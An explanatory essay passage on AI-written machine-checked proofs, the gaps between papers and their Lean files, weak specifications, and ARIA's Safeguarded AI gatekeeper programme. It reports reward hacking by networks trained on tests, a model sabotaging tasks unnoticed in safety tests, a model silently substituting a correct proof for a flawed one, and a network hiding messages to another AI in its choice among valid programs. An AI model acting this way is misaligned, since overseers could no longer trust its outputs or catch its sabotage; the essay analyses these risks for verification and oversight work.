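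Other Lean systems soon did better. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a difficult competition for university students. Some of these systems have also helped with research. In one project, a single mathematician guided an AI for ten days until it had written a Lean proof of a result in mathematical physics.

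### Gold medals without formal logic

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, each solving five of the six problems, but they wrote their solutions in ordinary language. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Scientific American, introducing an interview with two of the model's developers, presented this as progress because earlier models tended to give a wrong answer instead of none.

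These results count against the idea behind early logic-based AI that a capable reasoner has to work in a formal language. A network trained mostly on ordinary text can find long mathematical arguments without using one. Lean is still useful for checking the arguments.

Expert markers can read six Olympiad solutions in an afternoon, but research proofs take far longer to check. OpenAI reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had run a model on ten research-level problems and that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Later in 2026, OpenAI increasingly had a model find an argument in ordinary language first, then used AI to help translate it into Lean.

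OpenAI announced ten such results in August 2026, all on problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry". On 8 September the company claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The problem is whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions, and OpenAI claimed that they do not. Its model took about 88 hours to find the argument and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

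### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

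About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which took the figure from OpenAI's repository in late November. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 have Lean proofs. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, warns that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and has promised to add more proofs as it obtains them.

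On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. It said it had found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

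Experts have not yet examined most of the 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals, about 0.4 per cent, don't show how many are wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority that lack Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found only seven of them relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

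The same article quotes Alex Townsend of Cornell University, who thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. This seems right, because Lean catches mistakes such as a wrong sign, and a reader given 722 manuscripts at once cannot tell which of the unverified ones deserve months of work. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help others judge how reliable its successes are.

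A Lean proof does not make a result understandable. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Others were more positive. Hector Pasten in Chile found that the manuscripts he read cited other people's work better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era.

OpenAI made three more claims on 26 October. One concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considers what to do with it. Until OpenAI releases the proof, outsiders cannot check it by reading it or with a computer.

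### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

Even when a Lean proof exists, readers need to know what it proves. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a wrong proof of the theorem at the start of this section. The wrong proof used the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that neither factor was ever negative, although x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The model returned a correct proof with the right factorisation, and Lean accepted it. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

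Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean files is weaker because it needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean files differ in both a bound and the argument for it. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the lemma with its Lean version, it found the extra derivative in less than four minutes.

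The main result may still be correct. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The practical danger is that a mathematician might take the lemma from the paper and use it elsewhere, even though Lean has not checked that version.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop, which no method can do for every program. Like the earlier results about verifying networks, this concerns the worst case, so people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean file.

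Someone who only wants to rely on the theorem needs to read only the Lean statement and the definitions it uses, but this can be harder than it looks. In Lean's main library, for example, any number divided by zero is zero, because every division in Lean must have a value. Lean will therefore accept a proof that 1/x = 0 for some number x, namely x = 0. The library is still consistent, but it defines division by zero, which school arithmetic leaves undefined.

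### From theorems to software

The same division of labour works for programs, with the network writing both the code and a proof that the code meets its specification. Before AI could help, such proofs took a great deal of work. The proof for seL4, the operating-system kernel from the first section, took about 20 person-years, its developers reported in 2009. About 11 of these were spent on work specific to seL4, and the rest on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took only about two person-years. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines.

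The effort did make systems more secure. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann cites HACMS, a project at DARPA, the US military's research agency. In that project, expert attackers tried for a long time to break into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and verified components such as seL4 withstood the attacks.

Ammann also gives an example of how fast AI now writes ordinary code. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology software package on its own, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, proving a package of that size correct by hand would take about 20 person-years. The real figure could be higher or lower, because difficulty depends on the program and the specification, but she writes that proof effort has tended to scale badly as systems grow.

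Networks can already write some of these proofs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), co-written by Max Tegmark, gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the writer usually has to supply more of the steps. The problems also differed between languages, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

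In VERINA, another test from 2025, models had to write the code, the specification and the proof separately, all in Lean. The best model wrote correct code for more than 60 per cent of the tasks but found a proof for fewer than 5 per cent on its first attempt. Companies have since replaced the models used in both tests, and Lean systems have become much better at mathematics, so current models would probably score much higher. In industry, Microsoft has used Lean to verify cryptographic algorithms in SymCrypt, its encryption library, according to Lean FRO.

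### A sorting program that passes and fails

VERINA's results for specifications are more worrying than its results for proofs. Only about half of the specifications that the best model wrote were both sound and complete, and better proof search will not fix a bad specification.

Suppose the specification requires only that the output is in order, meaning that for any positions i < j, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. A program that always returns the empty list meets this requirement.

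1. The empty list has no positions.
2. So it has no pair of positions that could be in the wrong order.
3. So the output is in order for every input.

Lean would accept this proof even though the program would be useless. Adding a second requirement is an obvious fix, but several plausible requirements also fail.

| Required of the output | Useless program that still passes | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
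|---|---|---|
| In order | Return the empty list | (empty) |
| In order and as long as the input | Return a list of zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order and with the same numbers, ignoring repeats | Sort, then delete duplicates | 1, 3 |
| In order and with each number as often as in the input | None | |

The third program could do real damage. If the list contained a company's payments, two payments of £50 would become one.

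The last specification allows only the correct output but doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program that tries every order until it finds the right one would satisfy it. With 20 different numbers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and checking a billion per second could take 77 years.

One ordinary test would expose the empty-list program, and a test with a repeated number would expose the one that deletes duplicates. Tests are therefore still useful after a proof, because they can reveal what the specification left out.

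This affects how people train networks as well as how they check finished programs. Networks rewarded for passing tests sometimes learn to pass without doing the job, such as by storing the expected answers. The British programme's first director, David Dalrymple, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof checker gives feedback that is much harder to exploit this way, because the program has to be right in every case. This depends on a good specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, training could reward the network for a program that always returns an empty list. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that help people inspect them for hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

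### What a proof says about its author

A checked proof also provides no information about the goals of the network that wrote it. GPT-6 Astra produced the ten results of August 2026, and Lean accepted every step, but the same model sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed in OpenAI's safety tests. The proofs would be just as valid if Astra were far more dangerous, so they give no reason to think it is safe.

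The checker also leaves the network some freedom, because many different programs meet even the strictest sorting specification. If a network can choose between two equally valid forms at 100 places in a long program, the checker would accept all 2¹⁰⁰ versions, and in principle the network could use its choice among them to pass a message to another AI system.

People who use only the checked theorem or program can mostly ignore the network's goals. Those goals matter when people also rely on the network for things the checker does not cover, such as choosing a specification or interpreting the result. For example, readers who trust the explanation in the Navier–Stokes paper are trusting more than Lean has checked. An agent that sends messages, spends money and runs experiments produces few outputs for which anyone has a specification.

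### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, the largest public attempt to extend machine-checked guarantees to such actions, has changed direction twice. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published the programme's first plan in early 2024, with Dalrymple as director and £59 million in funding. The plan drew on the same ideas as the guaranteed safe AI framework that he and his co-authors set out that year. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could be economically valuable in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade people that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a system that verifies each proposed action before allowing it.

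One strand of the programme would have paid a dedicated team to train specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple cancelled it in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the skills he had planned to fund. After he told colleagues that he would probably not select any of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they should not stop at once.

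ARIA moved the £18 million for this strand, nearly a third of the programme's budget, into tools. These include languages for describing physical systems, software that lets many AI agents work on one proof at the same time, and a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. The programme also plans to use neural certificates. For example, a network could learn a function like V in the previous section's random process when the system is too complicated for anyone to write the function by hand. A small checker would then confirm that the function has the required properties.

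The second change was that ARIA dropped the next round of funding for the programme's applications, although existing projects could finish. These applications were trials in physical systems, meant to demonstrate a safer way of using powerful AI than an open chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved wrong. One of the existing projects had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

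Ammann, who took over as director when Dalrymple became an adviser, set out the new plan in May 2026. She wrote that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It would start with cybersecurity, because AI is making attacks easier and a verified program can be useful without a model of the whole world. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. ARIA invited applications until 1 July 2026 from teams to build and verify critical software and from others to try to break it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

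Faster progress in AI made the proofs look easier to produce and companies look less likely to adopt the gatekeeper. The revised programme could make a great deal of software more secure, and it no longer depends on persuading companies to put their most powerful systems behind a verifier. It still depends on the behaviour of the AI that writes the proofs. Ammann's approach does not require blind trust in these models, but she writes that how much they can help depends on how reliable and aligned they are. She lists as an open question whether people should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
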